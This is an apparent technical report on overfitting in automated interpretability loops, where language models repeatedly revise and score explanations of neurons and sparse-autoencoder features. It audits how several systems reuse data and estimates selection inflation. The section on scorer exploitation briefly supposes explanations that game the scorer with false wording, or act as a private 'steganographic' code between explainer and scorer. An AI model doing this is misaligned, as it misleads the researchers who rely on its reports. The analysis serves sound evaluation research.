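# Overfitting when automated interpreters repeatedly refine explanations on activation data

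## How explanations of activations are written, scored and revised

Automated interpretation uses language models to describe, in ordinary words, what the parts of another neural network respond to. A system collects texts on which some part is active, has a language model describe what those texts share, and tests how well the description predicts activity on more text. Many systems then revise the description and test it again. Repeated revision risks overfitting, which means fitting the accidents of one data set instead of the pattern behind it. If a system uses the same recorded activity to guide the revisions and to compute the final score, the score can rise without the description becoming more accurate.

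### Neurons, features and activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long series of numbers for each one. The elements that compute these numbers are called neurons, and a neuron's output on a given token is its activation. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they activate in contexts that have little in common, so no short phrase describes them well. Researchers therefore often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to represent the model's activations with a few active features from a very long list. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used lists of up to 262,000 features, of which fewer than 60 were active at a time, in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Their explanations of features scored well above their explanations of neurons. In this report, "unit" means either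 a neuron or a feature.

Because features activate sparsely, data on any one of them can be scarce. In a sample of ten million tokens, about 30% of the features in one large SAE activated no more than 200 times, and 15% never activated at all. Anyone testing many explanations of a rarely active feature will soon be reusing the same few passages.

### One feature, from first guess to revision

Take an invented feature that is active on numbers giving an oven temperature. Nobody knows this at the outset. An engineer runs the model over a large body of text, records where the feature activates, and keeps the passages with the strongest activations: "Bake at 180 degrees for 20 minutes", "Roast at 220 until the skin crisps", and a few dozen more. A language model, the explainer, receives these passages with the active tokens marked and writes a first explanation, "numbers in recipes". (Paulo and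 colleagues showed their explainer 40 passages per feature, each 32 tokens long.)

Another language model, the scorer, gets the explanation and some passages without their activations, and predicts where the feature is active. It does well on a passage about roasting but badly on "Add 2 cups of flour", where it predicts activity but none was recorded. In a refinement loop, the explainer receives this error and changes the explanation to "oven temperatures in recipes", which raises the score. The loop continues until the score stops rising or the budget runs out, and any explanation scored along the way can be chosen as the final one.

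### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

An explanation score measures how well the scorer's predictions agree with the true activations. There are several ways to compute it, and they reward somewhat different things.

In simulation, the scorer predicts a number for every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations. Write p for the predictions, a for the true activations, and a bar for an average:

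r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² · Σ(aᵢ − ā)²]

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and a score near 0 means that they have no linear relation to them. For the baking passage, the two explanations might lead to these predictions:

| | Bake | at | 180 | degrees | for | 20 | minutes | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
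| "Numbers in recipes" | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.59 |
| "Oven temperatures in recipes" | 0 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |

The first explanation loses most of its points on the "20" in "20 minutes". The second leads the scorer to predict too high an activation for "degrees", which lowers its score only slightly. Correlation ignores scale, so a scorer that predicted half of each of these values would get the same score.

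Detection is coarser because the scorer reads whole passages and decides whether each one activates the unit. Given the explanation "numbers in recipes", it would correctly answer yes to "Preheat the oven to 200 degrees" but incorrectly answer yes to "Add 2 cups of flour". With the revised explanation, it would classify both correctly.

Fuzzing tests an explanation on individual tokens. The test marks some tokens in a passage, and the scorer uses the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens are the active ones. If a feature is active on "180" but not on "20", the scorer should answer yes to "Bake at «180» degrees for 20 minutes" and no to "Bake at 180 degrees for «20» minutes". A scorer given the explanation "numbers in recipes" would answer yes to both.

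Detection and fuzzing in this form come from Paulo and colleagues. *Automating interpretability with agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes their Delphi library as the current standard for labelling SAE features. An explanation that picks out the right tokens but misses the contexts can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection, so it is worth running both. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate 81 explanations. The ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, so each score partly reflects human judgement but none can replace it.

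The cost of scoring explanations affects the risk of overfitting. Fuzzing and detection cost at most a fifth as much as simulation, and Paulo and colleagues hope that this will make feedback loops practical. It probably will, but it also lets a loop try more candidate explanations on the same passages, which raises the chance that one scores well by luck.

### OpenAI's 2023 experiment

The explain-and-score procedure goes back to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). The paper used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of a version of GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, and then to simulate each neuron from its explanation. Most of the explanations were poor. The average score was 0.15, compared with 0.18 for explanations by people, according to Chinese university lecture slides on the paper, *用 AI 來解釋 AI* ("Using AI to explain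 AI"). Well over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored 0.8 or more.

When each explanation was written only once, this design used separate excerpts for writing and testing. According to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), GPT-4 wrote each explanation from the five excerpts with the strongest activations, then simulated the neuron on five to ten new ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) similarly gives the explainer five of a feature's most strongly activating text fragments, and the scorer five other strongly activating fragments plus five random ones.

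OpenAI's summary of the work reports that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to an explanation and then revised it based on the neuron's activations on them. The lecture slides give an example in which the excerpts with the strongest activations suggested that a neuron responded to the word "all". A new sentence containing "all" produced no strong activation, which ruled out that explanation and led to a better one, "not all".

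It is harder to judge how much of the general rise came from better explanations, because OpenAI's summary does not identify the excerpts used to score the revisions. The gain is a fair measurement if GPT-4 saw only the counterexamples, revised each explanation once, and the scoring excerpts played no part in the process. If the researchers instead tried several revisions and kept whichever scored best on the usual handful of excerpts, some of the gain is luck. The paper also lists investigations into a "negative finding" in the revision work among its contributions, so at least one version of the procedure seems to have worked less well than hoped.

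Later systems rely more on iteration. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) refine explanations through a tree of revisions and try to falsify them with sentences that do not activate the feature but closely resemble ones that do. *NeuronScope* (2026) divides a neuron's behaviour into separate meanings and uses activation feedback to refine the explanation of each.

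### How a holdout stops being independent

A standard defence against overfitting in machine learning is to train a model on one set of examples and test it on a separate set, called a holdout. A model that has merely memorised its training data does badly on the holdout, so engineers can detect overfitting by comparing the two results. In the oven example, the passages the explainer read are the training data and the passages the scorer worked on are the holdout.

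The explainer writes its first explanation, "numbers in recipes", without seeing the scoring passages, so the score may be off by chance but isn't biased. If it then reads a scoring passage about flour and revises the explanation to "oven temperatures in recipes", the new score can be biased because that passage helped produce the explanation. By the fifth revision, the explainer may have read a dozen of the scoring passages. It might then write "oven temperatures in recipes, especially for sourdough and lasagne" only because the passages it had got wrong happened to be about sourdough and lasagne.

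Hiding the scoring passages from the explainer does not fully prevent overfitting. Even if the loop returns only a score, keeping the higher-scoring wordings and dropping the rest selects explanations based on those particular passages, and the next attempt starts from that selection. This is adaptive reuse, which means running new analyses on a data set after seeing the results of earlier ones. Activation data form an in-loop set if their examples or scores influence revision, selection or the decision to stop, even if the code labels them "validation" or "test". A sealed test set influences nothing until the final explanation is fixed.

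### Selection inflation, scorer exploitation and sampling mismatch

Adaptive reuse is only one reason a refined explanation's score can be too high, and fixing it does not fix the others.

**Selection inflation** is the part of a score that disappears on new data drawn in the same way. Suppose a loop tries twenty wordings of the oven explanation on 50 passages, and each wording would classify 80% of passages correctly in the long run. If the wordings make mistakes independently, they will typically get between about 35 and 45 passages right, and the loop will report the one that got 45, or 90%. On 50 new passages from the same source, that wording should get about 40 right, or 80%, so about ten points of its reported score were selection inflation.

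Choosing explanations by score can make them more accurate. *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) presents SASC, a method that writes five candidate explanations, generates 20 test sentences for each, and returns the candidate whose sentences best separate strong responses from weak ones. On 54 artificial units with known answers, SASC found the right explanation 88% of the time, against 75% for a version without the scoring step. But SASC reports the chosen explanation's score on the same sentences used to select it, so that score tends to be too high.

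**Scorer exploitation** occurs when wording raises an explanation's score, even on fresh data, without making the explanation truer. For example, a scorer might answer no too often at detection, and one candidate explanation might happen to end with the false remark that a rare feature "is active in a great many passages, even where the link is faint". The remark makes the scorer answer yes more readily, so it recognizes more of the active passages, which make up half the test set. It still rejects the other half because those passages are plainly about something else. The score would also rise on the next thousand passages, so a loop that keeps the highest-scoring explanation will keep the remark.

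An explanation could also act as a private code between explainer and scorer, predicting activations well in a way that people cannot interpret. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) discuss this possibility as "steganography" in *Automated Interpretability*, their course notes on the OpenAI paper. Bills and colleagues found that people generally preferred the explanations with higher scores. This is somewhat reassuring about explanations from a short process, but less so about explanations optimized for score over many rounds, because each round is another chance to find wording that suits only the scorer.

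**Sampling mismatch** is a difference between the inputs tested and the inputs the explanation claims to cover. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" and an explanation that reads "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong. The OpenAI score uses ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random. The top five all contain "2000", so only a random excerpt containing "2001" could reveal the error. If a share p of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or roughly 5p. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", that chance is about 0.5%. The false explanation will therefore almost always get a perfect score, even if it is tested again on ten more excerpts chosen in the same way.

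The samples used to score an explanation have to favour text that activates the feature, because ten fragments of 64 tokens drawn purely at random would usually contain no strong activation. But a test on such samples can miss activations that fall between the strongest examples and random text. Paulo and colleagues saw this when they scored explanations on all ten deciles of a feature's activations. Explanations written only from the strongest examples were concise and specific, but their accuracy dropped sharply on the weaker deciles. A test on the strongest examples alone would not have shown the drop.

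Huang and colleagues also tested how far high scores can be trusted, using 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. They tested each explanation on sentences written to match it and on sentences known to activate the neuron. Only 64% of the strings that an explanation covered activated the neuron, and the explanations covered only 50% of the strings that did. Within this group, the original scores did not predict the test results (correlation −0.1), though the narrow range of scores left little room for a correlation. Some of the shortfall may be selection inflation, because these neurons came from the top 0.6% of a very large set, ranked using only ten excerpts each. Rescoring on ten fresh excerpts per neuron, drawn the same way, would have lowered the scores that were high by luck, but it would not have fixed the problem of explanations like "2000 and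 2001" or of wording that happens to suit the scorer.

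## Finding where a loop reuses its data

A refined explanation's score is hard to judge without knowing which data shaped the explanation and which produced the score. Papers tend to scatter this information, with the sampling in one section, the number of candidates in an appendix and the stopping rule in a prompt. The label "held-out" isn't enough to establish it either. More and more systems need this check. *From Input to Output* (2026), a paper on SAE features, cites several recent methods in which a language model agent runs its own tests and refines its explanations as it goes.

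### What to record for each data set

An audit starts with a list of every set of texts or images for which the project recorded activations, including any test sentences that a language model wrote during the loop. For each set, write down the answers to four questions:

1. What does the explainer receive from it: texts, activations, scores or nothing?
2. How many candidates does the scorer test on it, counting those the loop throws away?
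3. Can a result on it stop the loop?
4. Does it supply the published score?

A set gives an independent score if the answers are "nothing", "one", "no" and "yes". For the oven-temperature feature, the record might look like this:

| Data | Explainer receives | Candidates tested | Can stop the loop | Supplies published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 strongest passages | Texts and activations | 0 | No | No |
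| 50 scoring passages | Scores and mistakes | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| 50 spare passages | Nothing | 0 | No | No |

The published score comes from an in-loop set. The engineer could fix this by using the 50 spare passages as a sealed test set and testing the final explanation on them once.

The candidate count should include every run, not only the one in the paper. If an engineer tries three versions of the explainer's prompt, each with 40 candidates per feature, the scorer has tested 120 candidates per feature on the same passages. Choosing between prompts causes less overfitting than choosing between candidates when the engineer compares prompts by their average score over hundreds of features. That average is fairly precise, while the loop picks each feature's explanation using only that feature's few passages.

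Some systems fine-tune their explainer or scorer on activation data. Those data also belong on the list, especially if they include activations from the units under test.

Choosing which features to refine can reuse data. Suppose a team applies its loop only to features whose first explanations scored badly, and uses those low scores as the baseline. Some of the scores were low through bad luck, so even an unchanged explanation would tend to score higher the second time. The team should measure the baseline again on the data it uses for the refined explanations. This could matter for *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, in which agents explained "difficult-to-interpret" features with 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than existing methods. If the researchers identified difficult features by their low scores and didn't measure the baseline again, part of the gain is regression to the mean.

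### Choosing and reporting on the same held-out set

In *NeuronScope* (January 2026), the explainer reads the excerpts on which a neuron is most active and drafts a broad explanation. The system splits the draft into single conditions, groups the similar ones, and takes one representative explanation from each group. Neurons averaged about five groups in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in two smaller models.

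A refinement loop then works on each representative separately. In each of up to five rounds, GPT-4o writes eight candidates, a simulator scores them on held-out excerpts, and the system keeps the best one. The prompt for the next round lists the earlier explanations with their scores, from highest to lowest, and includes an instruction to refine the top one. The simulator therefore scores up to 40 new candidates per group, or about 200 for a typical Llama neuron. In defining the score, the paper calls the held-out excerpts a validation split, the usual name for data that guide choices during development, and it describes no third set. The published score therefore most likely comes from the same excerpts that were used to pick the explanation.

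Refinement raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10 in each of twelve layers across three models. The score rose from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama and from 0.517 to 0.619 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. But the comparison favours refinement, because the system picks the unrefined explanation for its central position in the group, regardless of its score, while the refined one is the best of up to 40 attempts on the same excerpts. Some of the gain is almost certainly selection inflation, and the paper doesn't give the number of held-out excerpts, which would help to estimate how much.

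Choosing the highest score pushes the result up for every neuron, so averaging across neurons doesn't remove the selection inflation. With 200 neurons in each layer, the averages are fairly precise, but only because good luck on one neuron cancels bad luck on another.

*NeuronScope* also reports that scores for 20 Llama neurons rose in the early rounds and levelled off after about five, and interprets this as the explanations reaching a stable quality. If the score reported for each round is the best so far, the scores would follow much the same pattern even if the candidate explanations differed only by luck, because each new record is harder to beat than the last.

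One example shows how selection might affect an explanation's wording. A neuron in layer 5 of Llama responds to the names of certain American towns, such as Corvallis, Pullman and Rolla, often near a mention of a university. According to the first of the system's three refined explanations, it responds most strongly to "Rolla", "consistently producing significant activation patterns across diverse contexts". Rolla may be the strongest trigger, or it may just have been common in the held-out excerpts. Testing on fresh excerpts would help to decide which. The words after "Rolla" don't describe which text activates the neuron, but they could still change the simulator's predictions.

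Best-of-k selection is a simpler case of the same problem. A 2024 system from the research lab Transluce, whose descriptions *NeuronScope* uses for comparison, has an explainer write several descriptions of a neuron from the inputs that activate it most strongly. A simulator then tests how well each description predicts activations on held-out inputs. None of the descriptions influences the next, but a fair score for the winner still needs a second held-out set, because the first was used to choose it. Transluce also fine-tuned both the explainer and the simulator, so an audit should list the activations used for training.

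A tree of revisions, like the one Ma and colleagues use, can quickly produce many candidate explanations. If each explanation gets three revisions, a tree three levels deep contains 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 revisions. Ma and colleagues report in their abstract that the tree improves explanations, but they don't describe there how they divided the data. The split matters especially for the near-miss sentences they use to falsify explanations. If the explainer has already narrowed an explanation to exclude particular sentences, retesting it on those sentences is weak evidence of how it would do on others.

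### Loops that write their own tests

A loop can avoid a fixed scoring set by generating new test sentences as it runs. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 reads the ten passages that most strongly activate a feature, taken from Neuronpedia, a public website that displays SAE features, and proposes four explanations. For each one, it writes a sentence that should activate the feature, checks how strongly the feature responds, and then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation, or keeps it and tries a different sentence. The loop ends when GPT-5 has accepted or rejected every explanation or reached a turn limit. GPT-5 then combines the accepted explanations.

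This can correct mistakes. The baseline explanation of one feature in Qwen3-4b was that it activates on negative contractions with "n't". When SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", the feature did not activate, and the final explanation covers only "can't".

Han and colleagues measured SAGE's results in two ways. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written by a language model from the final explanation, that activate the feature to at least half its maximum in the original ten passages. Predictive accuracy is the simulation score on held-out passages with high, medium and low activation. The explainer didn't read these held-out passages, and the loop as described never uses them, so SAGE has a separate final test.

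The baseline was a single explanation by GPT-5, written from the same kind of examples:

| Model | Layer | Generative accuracy, baseline → SAGE | Gain | Predictive accuracy, baseline → SAGE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 | 0.26 → 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.62 → 0.80 | 0.18 |
| | 7 | 0.57 → 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.11 |
| | 11 | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.04 |
| | 23 | 0.12 → 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.16 |
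| Qwen3-4b | 3 | 0.22 → 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.68 → 0.72 | 0.04 |
| | 7 | 0.25 → 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.64 → 0.66 | 0.02 |
| | 11 | 0.12 → 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.65 → 0.65 | 0.00 |
| | 23 | 0.09 → 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.65 → 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 3 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.68 → 0.83 | 0.15 |
| | 7 | 0.30 → 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.05 |
| | 11 | 0.36 → 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.70 → 0.74 | 0.04 |
| | 23 | 0.28 → 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.64 → 0.67 | 0.03 |

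Generative accuracy rose by 0.28 on average and predictive accuracy by 0.07. Generative accuracy is close to the test inside the loop, where GPT-5 also writes a sentence from an explanation and checks whether the feature responds. The difference between the two gains seems to come from the loop keeping explanations that do well at this kind of task. It isn't selection inflation, because the final sentences are new. An explanation that is too narrow can do very well at this task. For example, the explanation "can't" would get a perfect generative score even if the feature also responded to "cannot", but it would lose points on held-out passages containing "cannot".

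The two gains are also on different scales, one a success rate and the other a correlation, so comparing them doesn't show that three quarters of the generative gain was illusory. Still, the predictive gain is the better measure of how well the explanations describe the features. The paper's most striking figure, an improvement of 458%, is the rise in generative accuracy from 0.12 to 0.67 in layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b. Predictive accuracy in that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.68, which is still one of the larger gains.

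Each of these averages covers only ten features. If one feature's correlation rose by 0.5, the average for its layer would rise by 0.05, and eight of the twelve predictive gains are no larger than that. Still, eleven of the gains are positive and the other is zero. If gains and losses were equally likely, all eleven nonzero changes would be positive only about once in 2,000 tries. The improvement is probably real, but its size in any one layer is very uncertain.

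Han and colleagues may have reused the held-out passages when they compared 5, 10 and 15 initial explanations by predictive accuracy (0.648, 0.664 and 0.667, respectively). They recommend 10. Choosing among scores this close could inflate the result only slightly, and the main experiments used four initial explanations anyway.

The agents in *Multi-shot AutoInterp* also test their ideas on new sequences and revise them based on the activations. The abstract doesn't specify whether the 7.7% gain was measured on sequences that the agents never used. More testing doesn't guarantee a higher score, because the agent in *automating interpretability with agents 2* only matched the scores of Delphi's simpler procedure.

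*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a system for image models, shows more directly how much a gain can depend on the choice of test. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator produces five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures is the score. The language model then receives a scoreboard of earlier concepts and proposes another. For one neuron, the scoreboard started with "pool table" at 0.88 and "dumbbell" at 0.72, and the third round produced "weightlifting" at 1.46. After ten rounds and a final attempt to summarise the best concepts, the system returns the highest-scoring one.

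The researchers tested the final labels with CoSy, a benchmark that generates pictures of the concept and compares the neuron's response to them with its response to ordinary photographs. The main measure, AUC, is the probability that a picture of the concept activates the neuron more strongly than a random photograph does. In a second test without generated images, another model rated how well each photograph in a large collection fit the label, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the neuron's activations.

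Averaged over six networks, AUC was 0.90 for the best label from the starting vocabulary and 0.95 for the label LINE returned, and it rose in every network. The correlation on real photographs barely changed, from 0.045 to 0.047, rising in three networks and falling in three. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this difference to the loop's score, which is much closer to CoSy's measures than to the correlation.

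Part of the AUC gain also seems to depend on the image generator. The loop and CoSy both used SDXL. When the researchers switched the loop to FLUX.1, AUC fell to 0.93, while the correlation stayed about the same at 0.046. So perhaps 0.02 of the 0.05 gain comes from using the same generator for both. LINE still beat the older methods on CoSy after the switch, and on average it had the highest correlation on real photographs too. But refinement contributed little to that lead, since the unrefined labels did almost as well.

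### How often a revision would win by chance

Papers that report how often the refined explanation beats the original need a different check. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, May 2026) introduces InterpAgent, which prompts a language model for one explanation and then has the same model revise it up to four times. For each candidate explanation, the system builds 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It computes seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and a language model's rating of the explanation, then ranks the candidates on each measure and averages the ranks. The measures with the weakest results guide the next revision.

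A revised explanation ranked first for about 80% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, and for 64% with GPT-4o mini. The paper concludes that refinement consistently improves on the original explanation.

But four revisions compete against one original. Suppose the five candidates are interchangeable, so that each is equally likely to rank first. The original then wins one time in five, and some revision wins the other four. With m revisions, the chance that one of them ranks first is

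m / (m + 1),

which is 50% for one revision, 67% for two, 75% for three and 80% for four. A loop that merely reworded the explanation could therefore get the 80% reported for the stronger models.

The detailed results look much like an even split for those models. The numbers are percentages of features for which each candidate ranked first:

| Model and layer | Features | Original | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
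|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five interchangeable candidates | | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | 60 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 200 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 100 | 21.0 | 27.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 17 | 100 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 13 | 1,500 | 39.1 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 18.1 |

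With Claude, the original ranked first for 10 features, where an even split would give 12. With Gemini, it ranked first for 41 features in layer 17 and 21 in layer 13, where an even split would give 40 and 20. A chi-squared test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. That probability is 88% for Claude, 51% for Gemini in layer 17 and 27% for Gemini in layer 13, so none of these splits differs clearly from an even one.

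GPT-4o mini's originals won almost twice as often as an even split would predict, and its first revisions won less than half as often. The paper describes the 64% as a smaller but still consistent gain, although five interchangeable candidates would give 80%. The first revision, at least, seems to have done more harm than good.

These results don't show that refinement failed with the stronger models, because a win rate doesn't measure the size of each win. Suppose refinement corrected a badly wrong explanation for one feature in ten and only reworded the rest. Revisions would then rank first for 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 80% = 82% of features, which is too close to the 80% expected from rewording alone to distinguish with 60 features. Refinement probably did make some corrections this large. For one feature, the original explanation was expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting,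 while all four revisions mention informal French, which is clearly present in the examples.

The 80% baseline is also not always right, because it assumes that the revisions differ from one another as much as they differ from the original. If the four revisions were close paraphrases with nearly identical scores, they would amount to one competitor, and a revision would rank first only about half the time. The four French explanations are close paraphrases, even though the system asks for diverse ones. Noise in the scores would still separate paraphrases somewhat, so chance alone could plausibly produce a win rate anywhere from 50% to 80%. The rules also let the loop stop before the fourth revision, which lowers the chance rate for the features where it did. An 80% win rate could therefore reflect no benefit or a considerable one, and even GPT-4o mini's 64% might be better than chance.

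To narrow this down, the researchers could add a control in which the same model writes five explanations independently from the original examples and the same ranking is used to choose the best one. They could then compare it with the refinement loop's best explanation on prompts that neither process had used. Luck can help the chosen explanation in both cases, so any remaining difference would come from the feedback.

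The ranking also seems to compare candidates on different prompts. Two of the seven measures don't depend on an explanation's wording. One is Cohen's d, the difference between the average activations on the two groups of prompts, divided by their standard deviation. The other is a p-value for the same difference. If every candidate had been tested on the same 24 prompts, d would be the same for all of them. But for the French feature, d was 2.53 for the top-ranked revision and −0.72 for the fourth-ranked one. For another feature, it ranged from 0.55 to 13.07.

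InterpAgent most likely tested each candidate on prompts it had built for that candidate. The instructions for its ranking tool describe fetching activating and non-activating examples from Neuronpedia, but examples sorted by true activation could not produce a negative d, because every activating example would have a higher activation than every non-activating one. If each candidate did have its own prompts, one could rank above another only because its prompts were easier.

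The candidate with the negative d also has a perfect detection score of 1.00. The two numbers can't both come from the same prompts if the detection labels reflect the feature's true activations. Detection may have used other examples, or its labels may have been based on which prompts the explanation predicted would activate the feature. In the second case, the score would show only that a language model could tell the two groups of prompts apart, not that the feature activated differently on them.

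Giving each candidate new prompts makes it harder for the explainer to memorise particular texts. But the winner may still have ranked first because its prompts happened to favour it, and the paper describes no further test of it.

InterpAgent can also choose which features to explain, and the data may overlap here too. It looks for features that respond more to one category of prompts, such as a family of languages, than to the others. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando then report that the selected features respond more strongly to prompts from their category than to random ones, with p below 0.0001. They report using 500 prompts per language at both steps. If these were the same prompts, the features were very likely to pass the later test, because they had been selected using a very similar one. Testing them on new prompts from the same languages would avoid this problem.

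### The systems compared

The column on final tests describes only the data. A test on separate data can still favour a loop that optimised for something similar to what the test measures, as CoSy does with LINE.

| System | Data that guide the loop | Candidates | Separate final test | Gain over no refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NeuronScope* | "Held-out" excerpts, with scores returned to the explainer | Up to 40 revisions per group of meanings | None described | 0.05 to 0.10 in correlation, partly selection inflation |
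| SAGE, from Han and colleagues | Sentences written by the loop, with activations | Four initial explanations plus revisions | Yes, held-out passages | 0.00 to 0.18 in correlation |
| InterpAgent, from Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | 24 prompts per candidate, apparently different for each | One original and up to four revisions | None described | A revision ranks first for 64% to 83% of features, against 80% for five interchangeable candidates |
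| LINE, from Zaigrajew and colleagues | Five generated pictures per concept | Ten starting labels and up to 11 new ones | Yes, new pictures and real photographs | 0.05 in AUC, 0.002 in correlation on photographs |
| *Multi-shot AutoInterp* | New sequences, with activations | Not in the abstract | Not in the abstract | 7.7% in prediction accuracy on difficult features |
| Tree search, from Ma and colleagues | Includes similar sentences that leave the feature inactive | A tree of revisions | Not in the abstract | Better explanations, with no figure in the abstract |

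## Estimating how much selection alone can raise a score

An audit can show that a loop used the same passages to select an explanation and compute its published score, but not how much of that score is due to luck. Estimating this roughly requires three numbers: how many candidates the scorer tested, how much a score varies between samples of passages, and how strongly the candidates' errors are correlated.

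### The best of k equal candidates

Suppose a loop tests k explanations that are all equally accurate, so only luck separates their scores. Let s be the standard error of a score, which is roughly how far it tends to fall from the score the same explanation would get on unlimited text of the same kind. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score exceeds the true one by s × mₖ on average. Here mₖ is the expected maximum of k draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

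| Candidates (k) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mₖ | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.16 | 2.75 |

With five candidates, the winner's score is already more than one standard error too high. Going from 40 candidates to 200 increases the excess by only about a quarter.

Candidates scored on the same passages don't have independent errors. "Oven temperatures in recipes" and "temperatures for baking" will mostly succeed and fail on the same passages. If the errors have correlation ρ, candidate i's error can be written as

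s√ρ · C + s√(1 − ρ) · Zᵢ,

where C is the same for every candidate, Zᵢ belongs to candidate i alone, and both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shared part moves all the scores up or down together, so it has no effect on which candidate wins, and it averages out to zero. Selection acts only on the second part, which gives

expected selection inflation = s · mₖ · √(1 − ρ).

With 40 candidates, as in *NeuronScope*, and s = 0.05, the inflation is 0.05 × 2.16 = 0.108 if ρ = 0, and 0.048 if ρ = 0.8. These values of s and ρ are assumptions, so neither result should be used to correct a published score.

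Averaging over units doesn't remove the inflation. With 200 units and ρ = 0.8, the average score will be about 0.048 too high, with a standard error of only about 0.003. Using four times as many passages per unit halves the inflation, because s is proportional to 1/√n for n passages. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) prove in *SOTA or Luck?* that the excess in the top score on a leaderboard of language models shrinks at the same rate.

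Many loops compare each revision with the best explanation so far and keep whichever scores higher. If the loop scores every candidate on the same passages, the explanation kept after 40 candidates is the one with the highest score, so the formula still applies with k = 40.

A loop of this kind can also make an explanation worse while its measured score rises. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, analyze a change that is harmful by exactly one standard error of the comparison. Luck makes the change look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and in those cases its measured effect is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average. With a standard error of 0.05, a revision that actually lowered the score by 0.05 would, in those cases, appear to raise it by about 0.03 on average.

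### Estimating the inputs from a loop's own results

For detection, an explanation that classifies a share p of n passages correctly has s = √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.057 for 80% accuracy on 50 passages. For the 20 independent wordings of the oven explanation, the inflation is 0.057 × 1.87 = 0.106, in line with the ten points found earlier.

Simulation scores are correlations, which have no such simple formula. An engineer can instead draw a new sample of the same size from the scored passages, with replacement, recompute the correlation, and repeat this a thousand times. The standard deviation of the results estimates s. The engineer should draw whole passages, because activations on neighbouring tokens are not independent.

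It isn't necessary to estimate s and ρ separately. The formula needs only s√(1 − ρ), which is the standard error of the difference between two candidates' scores, divided by √2. For detection, let q be the share of passages that one candidate classifies correctly and the other doesn't. If the candidates are equally accurate,

expected selection inflation ≈ mₖ · √(q / 2n).

If a typical pair of 40 candidates differs in this way on 5 of 50 passages, then q = 0.1 and the inflation is about 0.068. In Hu and Tang's study of loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions, a rewrite changed whether the answer was right on roughly 3% to 20% of items. If rewritten explanations differed at similar rates, the inflation for 40 candidates and 50 passages would be between 0.04 and 0.10.

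All of this assumes that the candidates are equally good. If some really are better, a high score is partly deserved. Write e for s√(1 − ρ), and t for the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies. Hu and Tang show that, for normally distributed values, the winner's measured lead over the average candidate divides as follows:

- real lead = mₖ · t² / √(t² + e²)
- selection inflation = mₖ · e² / √(t² + e²)

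With 40 candidates and both t and e equal to 0.05, the winner scores about 0.153 above the average candidate. Half of that lead is real, and the other half, 0.076, is inflation, compared with 0.108 when the candidates are equally good. Subtracting e² from the variance of the candidates' scores gives an estimate of t². This estimate will be poor for a single unit with few candidates, so it makes sense to pool it over many units.

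Xu and colleagues offer a method that handles correlated and unequal candidates together. It starts from a table with a row for each of N test items and a column for each candidate. The steps are:

1. Draw m rows at random with replacement, where m is smaller than N.
2. Find the candidate that does best on the drawn rows, and subtract its score on the full table from its score on those rows.
3. Repeat several thousand times and average the differences.
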